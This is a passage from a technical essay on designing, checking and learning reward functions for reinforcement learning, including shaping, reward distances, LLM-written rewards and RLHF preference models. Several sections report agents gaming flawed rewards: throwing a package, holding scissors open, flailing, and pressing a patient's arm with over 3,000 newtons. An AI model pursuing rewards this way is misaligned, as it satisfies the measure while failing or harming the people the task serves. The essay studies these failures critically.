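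Many algorithms store old steps and train on them repeatedly, which makes this kind of mismatch likely. Bahrpeyma distinguishes recalculating only the arrival half of a stored shaping reward with a newer potential, which breaks the cancellation, from recalculating both halves with the current potential, which is consistent. But in the second case the agent works on a series of slightly different tasks, and the theorem doesn't show that it will learn well from them. If the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates, the guarantee applies instead to a larger problem whose state includes those estimates.

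In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tried to turn any bonus into a potential that depends on the action and the time, so that designers could add whatever bonus they liked without changing the best policy. According to Forbes and colleagues, Paniz Behboudian and co-authors later found that the conversion can change the best policy.

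### Bonuses that fade or get corrected

Behboudian and her co-authors proposed a simpler method. The agent can use any bonus at first, but the bonus's weight falls to zero in equal steps, so the agent finishes training on the original reward alone. If the robot's bonus of 1 for moves towards the goal fades over 1,000 episodes and c is 0.25, pacing still yields a net gain in reward for the first 500 episodes, and the robot then has to unlearn it in the remaining training time.

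Another method lets the agent keep a bonus during the episode and subtracts the accumulated total at the last step. This suits curiosity bonuses, which pay an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and don't naturally have the potential-based form. Forbes and colleagues tested both methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game whose rewards are so rare that an agent hardly ever finds one without a curiosity bonus. Neither method did better than the plain bonus, which isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

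Their own method, ADOPS, corrects a bonus only when it would change which action is best. When c = 1 and d = 2, the long route is worth 2 less than the short one, so ADOPS would leave unchanged a bonus of 1.5 for trying the long route but cut a bonus of 3 to slightly under 2. ADOPS did better than the plain bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. Its guarantee is weaker in practice, because it must estimate action values with the agent's own critics, and these estimates may be badly wrong early in training.

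### A test with unreliable guidance

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested whether a potential can be useful if its source is often wrong. Their agents controlled simulated robot arms and earned a reward of 1 for each step on which an object, such as a button or a light switch, was in its goal position. A small vision-language model, which takes both images and text, compared pairs of images and labelled one as closer to the goal. They trained a network on these labels to score each situation, then used the score either directly as an extra reward or as a potential with a maximum of 0.9.

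The model's judgements were poor. Always choosing the same image of the pair would have been right 49.5% of the time:

| Task | Correct judgements | Effect of the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster than without shaping |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Faster |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Faster |
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster, and better than a hand-written reward |
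| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly faster |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly faster |

On the button and window tasks, all runs with the potential came close to the best policy within 200,000 steps, while many runs without shaping never reached the goal. Using the same scores directly as an extra reward helped on the window and microwave tasks, but it stopped the agent from learning a good policy on the button, burner and light-switch tasks.

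The researchers then replaced the model's judgements with correct ones, reversed a fixed share of them, and ran the door task 20 times at each level of accuracy. Learning was clearly faster from 60% accuracy upwards. When every judgement was wrong, the agents at first did worse than unshaped ones, but still learned the task and eventually overtook them. Completely wrong guidance can't have helped by pointing towards the goal, so some of the benefit in the main experiment may come from something else, such as more varied exploration. With only five runs per method in most comparisons, the smaller differences are uncertain. Still, the experiment supports the main practical argument for potentials, that mistakes in the guidance slow learning but don't change what the agent finally learns.

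### Recovering a reward from behaviour

If several reward functions lead to the same behaviour, nobody can tell from the behaviour which one is right. Suppose somebody sees that the owner of the house always takes the short route to the goal. This fits c = 1 and d = 2, where the three returns are 4, 2 and 0. It also fits c = 2 and d = 1, where they are 1, −6 and 0. More observations of the same kind won't show which values are right.

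Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what remains unknown even with unlimited data. Apart from rewards for steps that can't occur, their main results are:

| Source of data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| A policy that takes all the best actions | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
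| Choices that are more likely the better they are | Potential-based shaping, and how a reward is split between chance outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Choices between gambles over trajectories | The same kind of shaping, and the scale |
| Noise-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the same kind of shaping and the scale |

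A person's mistakes can show an observer how much better one action is than another. In the second row, the person chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βA), where A is the action's advantage and β, which the observer knows, sets how reliably she chooses the best action. At β = 1, returns of 4, 2 and 0 lead her to choose the short route 87% of the time, the long route 12% and stopping 2%. From these frequencies, the observer can calculate that the short route's return is 2 higher than the long route's, which is 2 higher than the return from stopping. He still can't tell whether the returns are 4, 2 and 0 or 8, 6 and 4, since shaping that adds 4 to every return would leave the frequencies the same. If the person never made mistakes, the observer would learn only that the short route is the best choice, and returns of 4, 3.9 and 0 would fit equally well.

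Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues find that most of these sources are sufficient to find the best policy in the same environment. Noise-free comparisons are an exception because they don't show how much better one outcome is than another, which an agent needs to know to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes.

A reward that works in one environment can fail in another. Suppose a robot crosses a floor on which it slips 20% of the time. One reward function gives −1 for every attempt. Another gives 0 if the robot stays upright and −5 if it slips, which also averages −1. Both lead to the same behaviour on this floor, so observing that behaviour cannot distinguish them. On a floor where the robot slips half the time, the first still averages −1 per attempt, but the second averages −2.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if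 the data cannot distinguish rewards that divide the same average differently among outcomes, a learned reward can be wrong by any amount for actions whose transition probabilities have changed. This problem does not arise if the reward can depend only on the state and the action, not on what happens next. Potential-based shaping is less of a concern here because it leaves the best policy unchanged under any transition probabilities.

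These results also assume that the observer has the right model of how people choose. Real demonstrations are rarely perfect, and people's mistakes don't follow the formula exactly, so an observer may learn less from actual data than the table suggests, or draw the wrong conclusions.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The same ambiguity makes it hard to check a learned reward against a known one. Comparing them step by step would count harmless shaping as an error. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduces a distance called EPIC that avoids this. It first converts each reward function R into a standard form:

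C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. If one adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the averages change by exactly the opposite amount, so the standard form stays the same. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and takes

distance = √(1 − ρ) / √2

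as the result. The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping, positive scale or a constant, and 1 for exact opposites.

For example, suppose a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen and gets 1 for each step that ends in the kitchen. Shaping uses a potential of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall, with γ = 0.9, and all four possible steps count equally:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
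|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The correlation between the unconverted rewards is 0.88, which would give a distance of 0.24. After the conversion the distance is 0.

The random draws are also a weakness because they may combine states that never follow one another, such as a car on one street and then on another a mile away. A learned reward model has no training data for such steps, so its outputs there can be almost arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises this objection and proposes a distance that relies on more realistic transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with the related problem that a small sample of transitions may not contain the steps needed for the averages.

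*STARC* (2023) treats two rewards as equivalent in a given environment if they rank all policies in the same order. This happens if and only if one reward can be turned into the other by potential-based shaping, positive scaling and splitting the reward differently between chance outcomes. None of these changes affects STARC distances. The third does affect EPIC, which would give a nonzero distance between the two reward functions for the slippery floor, while a STARC distance would be 0. If the robot will stay on that floor, 0 is the right distance. If it might move to another floor, EPIC's nonzero distance is safer, since the two rewards could then lead to different behaviour.

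## Writing and checking a reward function

EPIC and STARC measure how far a new reward is from a known one, but a designer with a new task has no known reward. Usually she writes one, trains an agent on it, watches what the agent does, changes the reward and tries again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had written a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had refined their latest reward function by trial and error. Eighteen judged their rewards by watching the trained agent. Thirteen had changed a reward because the agent stopped improving, and seven because the agent had found a loophole in it.

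Designers revise rewards so many times partly because a reward has to both define the task and help the agent learn it. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else often defines the task exactly but is hard to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for whatever seems to help, usually without using a potential function.

### A test with thirty experts

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent in a small game called Hungry Thirsty. The agent moves on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10% chance on each step of becoming thirsty again. The score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. Each participant chose an algorithm, its settings and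 four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

One participant reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be free of thirst than free of hunger. This led to the following rewards:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |

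The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink for the whole game, which scores 0. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the smaller of the study's two grids. On a lucky trip, the agent reaches the food without getting thirsty, eats ten times and walks back thirsty. It earns 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 in 28 steps, less than the 8.4 it would earn by drinking for 28 steps.

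The participant had chosen a reward for each state by itself, but the agent adds the rewards up. A mediocre state that it can stay in forever can therefore be worth more than an excellent one that is hard to reach. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants judged states separately in this way, while only 30% mentioned how rewards would accumulate. They consider this approach the main reason so many of the rewards were wrong.

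Knowing about the problem didn't always prevent it. One participant warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food, yet their final reward function gave 0.5 for that state. The function worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but not in opposite ones. Staying at the water earns 0.5 per step in any layout, while going back and forth between food and water earns about 0.6 if they are three steps apart, but less than 0.4 if they are nine steps apart.

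Participants had to write one reward function that worked in every layout. In the easiest layouts, 25 of the 30 reward functions produced the correct optimal policy, but only 14 did in the hardest. The other 16 (53%) therefore did not encode the task.

Designers may do better if they consider one layout at a time. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people wrote either a separate reward for each of several small grid worlds or a single reward for all of them. They were faster with separate rewards, and the common reward that an algorithm inferred from these led to better results than the single reward did.

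### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Trial and error can also produce a reward that works well only with the algorithm the designer used. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards for Hungry Thirsty and varied settings such as the discount factor. One reward gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. During training, these agents avoided hunger for about 47 steps per game at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 6 at 0.99.

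A reward's rank at one discount factor barely predicted its rank at another. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of this is expected, because the discount factor can change which policy is best. The learning rate can't change that, yet varying it gave a correlation of only 0.11. Results also depended on the algorithm. With one of the participants' own rewards, agents avoided hunger for about 28 steps per game under one deep learning algorithm and 3 under another.

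To look for overfitting among the experts, Booth and colleagues took the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts. They retrained agents on all of these experts' rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a reward the expert had discarded clearly beat the submitted one under at least one algorithm. One expert discarded a reward that led to about 28 steps without hunger per game and submitted one that led to almost none. The 68% may include some mild cases, because an advantage of four steps per game under any of the three algorithms was enough to count.

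Overfitting makes it hard to compare algorithms fairly. If a researcher tunes the reward until her own algorithm does well and then tests a rival on the same reward, the rival starts at a disadvantage. Booth and colleagues suggest writing two versions of the reward, one that defines the task and another that the designer can tune to help a particular algorithm learn. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning a shaping reward, but they think a designer should change the task definition only if she has learned from the agent's behaviour that she misunderstood what she wanted.

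The study covered one small game, and real projects last longer than an hour. But real tasks are usually harder to specify than this game, whose score the participants knew from the start.

### Goals instead of numbers

People without training might find it easier to describe the result they want than to choose numerical rewards. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared the two approaches. In the study, a goal is a list of facts that should be true at the end, and a planner looks for the shortest way to make them true.

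Suppose the owner of a house wants her robot to take the long route. If the goal is only "at the destination", the planner will choose the short route, because it has fewer moves. If she adds "rug clean", it will choose the long one. A goal is underspecified if it also allows a trajectory other than the intended one, such as a second clean route of the same length. It is overspecified if a shorter list of conditions would be enough, as when she adds "front door shut" for a robot that can't open doors.

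Rani and colleagues asked people without AI expertise to write objectives, as goals or as rewards, that would produce a given behaviour, and to judge whether a given behaviour could result from an objective. Participants were about as accurate with rewards as with goals at both tasks, though they strongly preferred goals. The researchers had expected them to do better with goals.

This is compatible with the poor results of the thirty experts. Rani and colleagues used simple tasks with no randomness, and participants had to produce only one particular behaviour. The experts needed a reward that would work in twelve layouts of a game where thirst came at random. They may have struggled less with using numbers than with anticipating situations they weren't looking at, which could be just as hard with goals.

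Rani and colleagues also argue that rewards can express behaviours that goals cannot, such as an unnecessary detour. Their proof uses a reward of 0 for everything, which makes the detour optimal along with every other behaviour. By their own definition this reward is underspecified, so the proof doesn't show that a reward could single out the detour.

### Reward code from language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. Most systems repeat the same loop:

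1. A language model reads a description of the task, often along with the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions as short programs.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each one.
3. The system evaluates the policies and keeps the best reward or rewards.
4. The language model reads the results and writes revised versions.

Eureka, an influential early system, evaluates policies by their success rate and tells the language model how each part of the reward changed during training. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) argue that important differences in behaviour do not always show up in these numbers. They told a simulated humanoid robot to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package, which counted as a success because the package reached the target.

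A system called RDA first splits the instruction into subtasks, such as standing behind a package and staying in contact with it. A vision-language model watches videos of each trained policy, scores every subtask and describes what went wrong. RDA uses the description to revise the reward. For example, if the robot throws the package, the next version can reward contact during the push. On four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies followed the instructions better than Eureka's and succeeded about as often. But another AI model graded how well they followed the instructions, and it may have missed the same things as the model that selected the rewards.

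A reward term can sound relevant and still mislead the agent. In an example from *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a language model included a reward for open scissors in a task for robot hands. The agent learned to collect the reward by holding the scissors slightly open, without doing the task. Yang and colleagues use data from other tasks to estimate which parts of a reward affect success. The language model then leaves out the misleading parts and writes the reward once, instead of revising it in a loop. They report results on new tasks that match or beat those of systems that use the loop.

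### Which parts of the loop help

Researchers usually test such systems on different tasks, with different language models and amounts of training, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that puts 14 published methods into one program. Each method is a list of settings, so a researcher can change one setting without changing the others.

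BIRD compared six of the methods on simulated robot tasks. The same language model wrote all the rewards, and every method had eight rewards per round for five rounds, except one that used much less training. REvolve, which keeps a varied population of rewards instead of a single winner, did best overall. The others had surprisingly similar results.

The researchers then tested 30 design choices on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

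- using the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- scoring rewards by whether the trained policy succeeds at the task
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its conversation

Most of the others, including many of the researchers' own ideas, had small or unclear effects. Even revision, the purpose of the loop, often made little difference. On seven of ten robot-arm tasks, writing 16 rewards at once worked about as well as spreading the same number over several rounds of revision. Revision helped on the other three tasks, which were harder for the system.

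A small search over settings was more productive. Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 combinations of settings on four tasks. The resulting method ranked second across all 21 tasks, behind a variant that selected rewards using the benchmark's own reward.

They also used EPIC to measure the distance between the language model's rewards and the benchmark's own. Over the five rounds, this distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, and rose in ten. Rewards closer to the benchmark's didn't reliably produce better policies. Harmless shaping can't explain these results, because EPIC ignores it. The loop seems to find rewards that are good for training without recovering the benchmark's reward.

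### High scores for strange behaviour

The results of a loop that searches for high scores depend on what the score measures. Two of the BIRD researchers watched videos of the trained policies and rated whether each had done the task and whether it had done so in the way they would expect. On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, with the robots flailing wildly.

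The researchers also wrote two policies by hand to check whether the odd solutions were due only to the learning algorithm. One made the robot hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies, so the benchmark's reward function doesn't rule out such behaviour.

In another task, a simulated robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms, which would cause a real person severe pain.

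Only two people rated the robot, both of them authors, so their ratings may not represent what others would think. They agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether the robot had done the task (0.83). The force and the two handwritten policies are stronger evidence because they don't depend on anyone's taste.

The ratings also suggest a limit to judging policies by video, as RDA does. The raters' judgments of whether the robot had done the task correlated well with the benchmark's scores for robot arms (0.78), but poorly for robots that assist patients (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26). Force and speed are harder to see than a button being pushed, so a vision-language model will probably have the same difficulty unless it also receives measurements of them.

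### Checking a reward before training

A designer can find some mistakes in a reward function without training anything. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks and applied them to rewards from 19 publications on self-driving cars, ten of which they examined closely. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a problem, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

| What to look for | Example from driving |
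|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A penalty for changing lanes, even to avoid an erratic driver |
| Preferences that people would reject | A crash ranks above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | Driving is worthwhile despite frequent crashes |
| Loopholes that an agent can learn | A racing car stays in the middle of the track because that pays |
| Missing outcomes | Progress counts, but passengers' comfort doesn't |
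| Outcomes counted twice | Separate penalties for collisions and repairs both cover damage to the car |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the weights until the car drives well |
| An incomplete description | A publication omits the discount factor |

To check how the reward functions rank outcomes, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip with one that never leaves its parking space. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return. For example, one reward function published with the driving simulator CARLA adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for a collision that destroys the car. On a one-kilometre trip, crashing halfway returns about 501 and staying parked returns 0.

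In other cases, accumulated rewards outweigh a penalty that looks large. One reward function subtracts 10 for a collision but adds 5 every tenth of a second for driving at 5 metres per second, so a fifth of a second of driving offsets a crash. This is the same mistake as in Hungry Thirsty, where a small reward for each step also outweighed what the designer cared about most.

These calculations assume particular speeds and distances, and one of the seven rewards was for a racing game, where crashes injure nobody. But the margins are often so wide that other reasonable assumptions would hardly change the result.

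### How many crashes a reward accepts

A reward that prefers parking to a certain crash may still accept too high a risk of one. Knox and colleagues measure this with an indifference point, which is the break-even probability from the continuity axiom. It is the chance of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

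Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

Suppose a crash returns −10, staying parked −5 and a successful trip 10. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected return when the probability of a successful trip is p = 5/20 = 0.25, so driving has the higher expected return if the car completes more than one trip for every three crashes. If a full trip is one kilometre and crashes happen halfway, the car crashes once every 0.83 kilometres at this break-even point.

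For a published reward for crossing intersections, the three returns are −10.1, −1 and 0.8, which gives p = 0.83. Under this reward, a car that crashed on one attempt in seven would still have a higher expected return than one that stayed put. Knox and colleagues calculated the highest crash rate at which driving is still preferable to staying put under each of the nine rewards. They compared these rates with an estimate of how often drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 crash in the United States. All nine rates were higher than the estimate, and the lowest was about 2,000 times as high.

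A designer can also use the formula to choose a penalty. If staying parked returns 0, a successful trip returns 10, and the designer accepts at most one crash in 100,000 trips, a crash has to return about −1,000,000.

But such a penalty would stop the car from learning to drive. The car crashes often at first, so it would earn more reward by staying parked, and it would never get the practice it needs. A milder penalty lets it keep driving and improve.

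Knox and colleagues reply that the definition of the task shouldn't depend on how well the car currently drives. A penalty mild enough for a beginner will be too mild once the car has improved. They suggest starting with a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. I find this convincing as an argument about what the final reward should be, but they leave it to future experiments to test whether a car would learn well this way.

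Choosing the other weights is hard too, because comfort, time and injuries have no common unit. Knox and colleagues suggest using money. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per life. Even with a common unit, the reward can fail to match passengers' preferences. If reward is proportional to the distance covered, a car that always stops halfway earns as much as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

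### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

The crash test compares two trajectories. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from Muslimani and colleagues, extends the idea to a longer list. A person ranks several trajectories, or gambles over trajectories, and a program ranks the same ones by expected return. For every pair that the person compared, it checks whether the two rankings agree:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

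P is the number of pairs that the ranking by return and the person's ranking put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only by return, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose the robot's owner prefers the long route to the short one, and either to stopping. With a step cost of 1, the coefficient depends on the penalty d for dirtying the rug:

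| Penalty d | Short route | Long route | Stop | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

For trajectories with the same start, the coefficient ignores potential-based shaping and scale, as EPIC does, but it doesn't require a known reward.

The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, however much is at stake. Most people would rather stay parked than ride in a car that crashes 10% of the time, but a crash return of −50 makes driving the better choice. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is 0.67, even though maximizing this reward would put a dangerous car on the road. The choice of trajectories also matters, because a list without crashes can't show that the penalty for crashing is too small. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including very different kinds of behaviour. In Hungry Thirsty,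 coefficients based on 12 trajectories closely matched those based on 1,200.

In a test of the coefficient, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and tried to pick the reward that matched it better. They chose the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also had a chart of the two rankings. With the coefficient, they also rated their workload lower, at about 2 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.2.

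The study shows that people find it hard to predict an agent's behaviour from a reward function, even when they only have to choose between two. It is weaker evidence of how well the coefficient would work in practice. The "expert" ranking came from the game's own score, so it had none of the mistakes a person might make, and the researchers judged the trained policies by that same score. Participants also didn't have to write or repair a reward. A low coefficient shows that something is wrong, but the designer still has to work out which number to change, unless she lets an algorithm fit the reward to the rankings.

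## Learning a reward function from comparisons

People can often say which of two behaviours they prefer even if they can't score either one. An algorithm can look for a reward function that fits their choices. Paul Christiano and co-authors popularised this approach in 2017. It later became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers have used it to train chatbots such as ChatGPT.

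### From choices to numbers

The algorithm needs a formula that connects rewards to choices. Most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 depends on the difference between their returns:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂))

If the two trajectories have equal returns, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first is 50%. If the first trajectory's return is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%. The loss for each choice is −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the trajectory the person chose. The algorithm adjusts the reward function to minimize the total loss.

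For example, suppose the algorithm knows that the robot earns 10 for arriving and loses 1 per move, but has to learn the penalty d for dirtying the rug. The owner compares the two routes and chooses the long one:

| Guess for d | Short route | Long route | Probability of her choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 10 | −4 | 2 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

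The loss keeps falling as d rises, so fitting d to this one choice would raise it without limit. Suppose instead that she makes the same comparison ten times and chooses the long route seven times. The loss is now lowest when the formula gives the long route a probability of 70%, which requires its return to be higher by log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so d is 4.85. If she always chose the long route, her choices would show only that d is above 4.

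Most real systems replace d with a neural network that predicts a reward for each step. The algorithm adds up these predictions and uses the same loss.

### What people compare

Whole trajectories can take a long time to watch, so people usually compare short clips. The standard method replaces the returns in the formula with partial returns, the sums of the rewards inside each clip. It therefore assumes that people don't care what happens after a clip ends.

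Suppose c = 1 and d = 2, and the owner sees two clips. The first shows the robot's first two moves on the short route, and the second shows its first two moves on the long route. Both have a partial return of −2, so the formula predicts that she is equally likely to choose either. But the robot can still earn 6 after the first clip and only 4 after the second, so she has a good reason to prefer the first.

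Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If nothing is random, this is

regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

where V* is the value of a state under the best policy. The clip of the short route has a regret of 4 − (−2 + 6) = 0, and the clip of the long route has a regret of 4 − (−2 + 4) = 2. With regrets in place of partial returns, and the sign reversed because less regret is better, the formula gives the first clip a probability of 88%.

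Regret also equals minus the sum of the advantages of the clip's actions under the best policy. Knox and colleagues use this version when outcomes depend on chance. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins in the clip.

The two models can also disagree about which clip is better. In another example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends just before the crash, while the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because only the second includes a penalty. The models always agree if nothing is random and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task.

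### Which model predicts people's choices

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a game in which a delivery van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move costs 1 or 2, and there are small rewards for coins and small penalties for roadblocks. They taught online workers these rewards as amounts of money, then asked them to choose between pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. Since they knew the rewards, they could calculate each clip's partial return and regret:

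| Prediction | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% for every clip | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

With a loss of 0.57, the regret model typically gave people's answers a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the partial return model. Regret did better, but neither model predicts single choices well. Some of the loss was unavoidable because people could also answer that two clips were equally good, and no prediction can have a loss below 0.69 on such an answer.

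Pairs with the same difference in partial return provide more direct evidence. Among these, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it started, so they were evidently thinking about what would happen next.

The choice of model also affected the learned reward functions. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the partial-return model did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one. But the researchers had chosen some of the pairs to help the partial-return model. Without those pairs, that model did worse than random behaviour.

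Regret is harder to use because calculating it requires the best policy for a reward function that the algorithm is still learning, so the values change with every update. Knox and colleagues approximate them with successor features from a fixed set of policies. The model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which may not hold in tasks they don't know well.

### Training people to fit the model

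Researchers could also change how people answer instead of changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They tried to change how people turned what they wanted into choices, without changing what they wanted.

In one experiment, people saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. Their choices then fitted the corresponding model better, and the learned reward functions usually improved. This shows that people can follow either model, but a designer would already need the reward function to calculate those numbers.

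Training people is more practical. In a second experiment, ten people learned to judge clips by partial return, ten learned to judge them by regret, and ten received no such training. Both kinds of training made people's choices fit the intended model better, but only regret training led to better reward functions. The reward functions learned from the choices of people trained on partial return were comparatively poor.

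The researchers then trained people on the delivery game and tested them on a different game with a spaceship. The partial-return training carried over, but the regret training did not. The researchers suspect that learning to judge regret and then learning a new game was too tiring, and people in that group did report more trouble concentrating. A real project would need this kind of transfer, because its designer can't teach people to calculate regret under a reward function that nobody has written yet. Rewording the question takes less effort than training people, but had a clear effect only for some combinations of model and game.

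### Advantage mistaken for reward

If people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes that they choose by partial return, the algorithm will fit the best policy's advantages and treat them as rewards, because both models of choice add up one number per step. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines the consequences of this error.

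If the fit is exact, the mistake is harmless. The best actions in each state have an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages, so an agent that maximises the total will always take a best action. The advantages are also the rewards that shaping with the ideal potential would produce, so the agent learns quickly. It could also skip this training and choose the action with the highest advantage in each state.

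But comparisons between clips of equal length show only differences. If the algorithm adds a constant k to the number for every step, both clips' totals change by the same amount and the predicted choices stay the same. The learned advantages may therefore all be too high or too low. With c = 1 and d = 2, the robot should take the short route, but the constant can change its choice:

| Constant k | Short route | Long route | Stop | Robot's choice |
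|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −8 | −18 | −6 | Stop |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | Short route |
| 0.75 | 3 | 4 | −3.25 | Long route |
| 1.5 | 6 | 10 | −2.5 | Pace back and forth forever |

In the last row, the robot gains 1 each time it moves forward and back, so it never finishes. Rewards learned from partial returns have the same problem.

One remedy is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each step after the end. Comparisons with these clips give the algorithm a fixed reference point. In Knox and colleagues' simulations, this moved the highest number in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

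They also ran 1,080 simulations in small grid worlds to compare agents that used the learned advantages as rewards with agents that chose the action with the highest advantage. The two kinds of agent performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the learned advantages around any loop had a positive total and whether the best policy was to finish the task. Agents that used the advantages as rewards never finished if there was such a loop, and otherwise always finished, even when the best policy was to keep going.

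This may help explain why RLHF has worked well for chatbots. People compare single replies, and training then makes the chatbot write replies with high scores, without adding up scores over the conversation. Ignoring later turns in this way is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, but it is correct if they are advantages, because an advantage already includes later consequences. The program is the same under either interpretation, but the difference would matter if a developer added up the scores over a whole conversation.

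### Means treated as ends

People may choose a clip because it ends in a promising state. If the algorithm then rewards the agent for being in that state, it treats a means as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example in which this leads to the worst possible policy. It has three states:

- a common state with a reward of 0, which the agent can leave with probability ε at each step
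- an instrumental state with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay or move on
- a goal state with a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state

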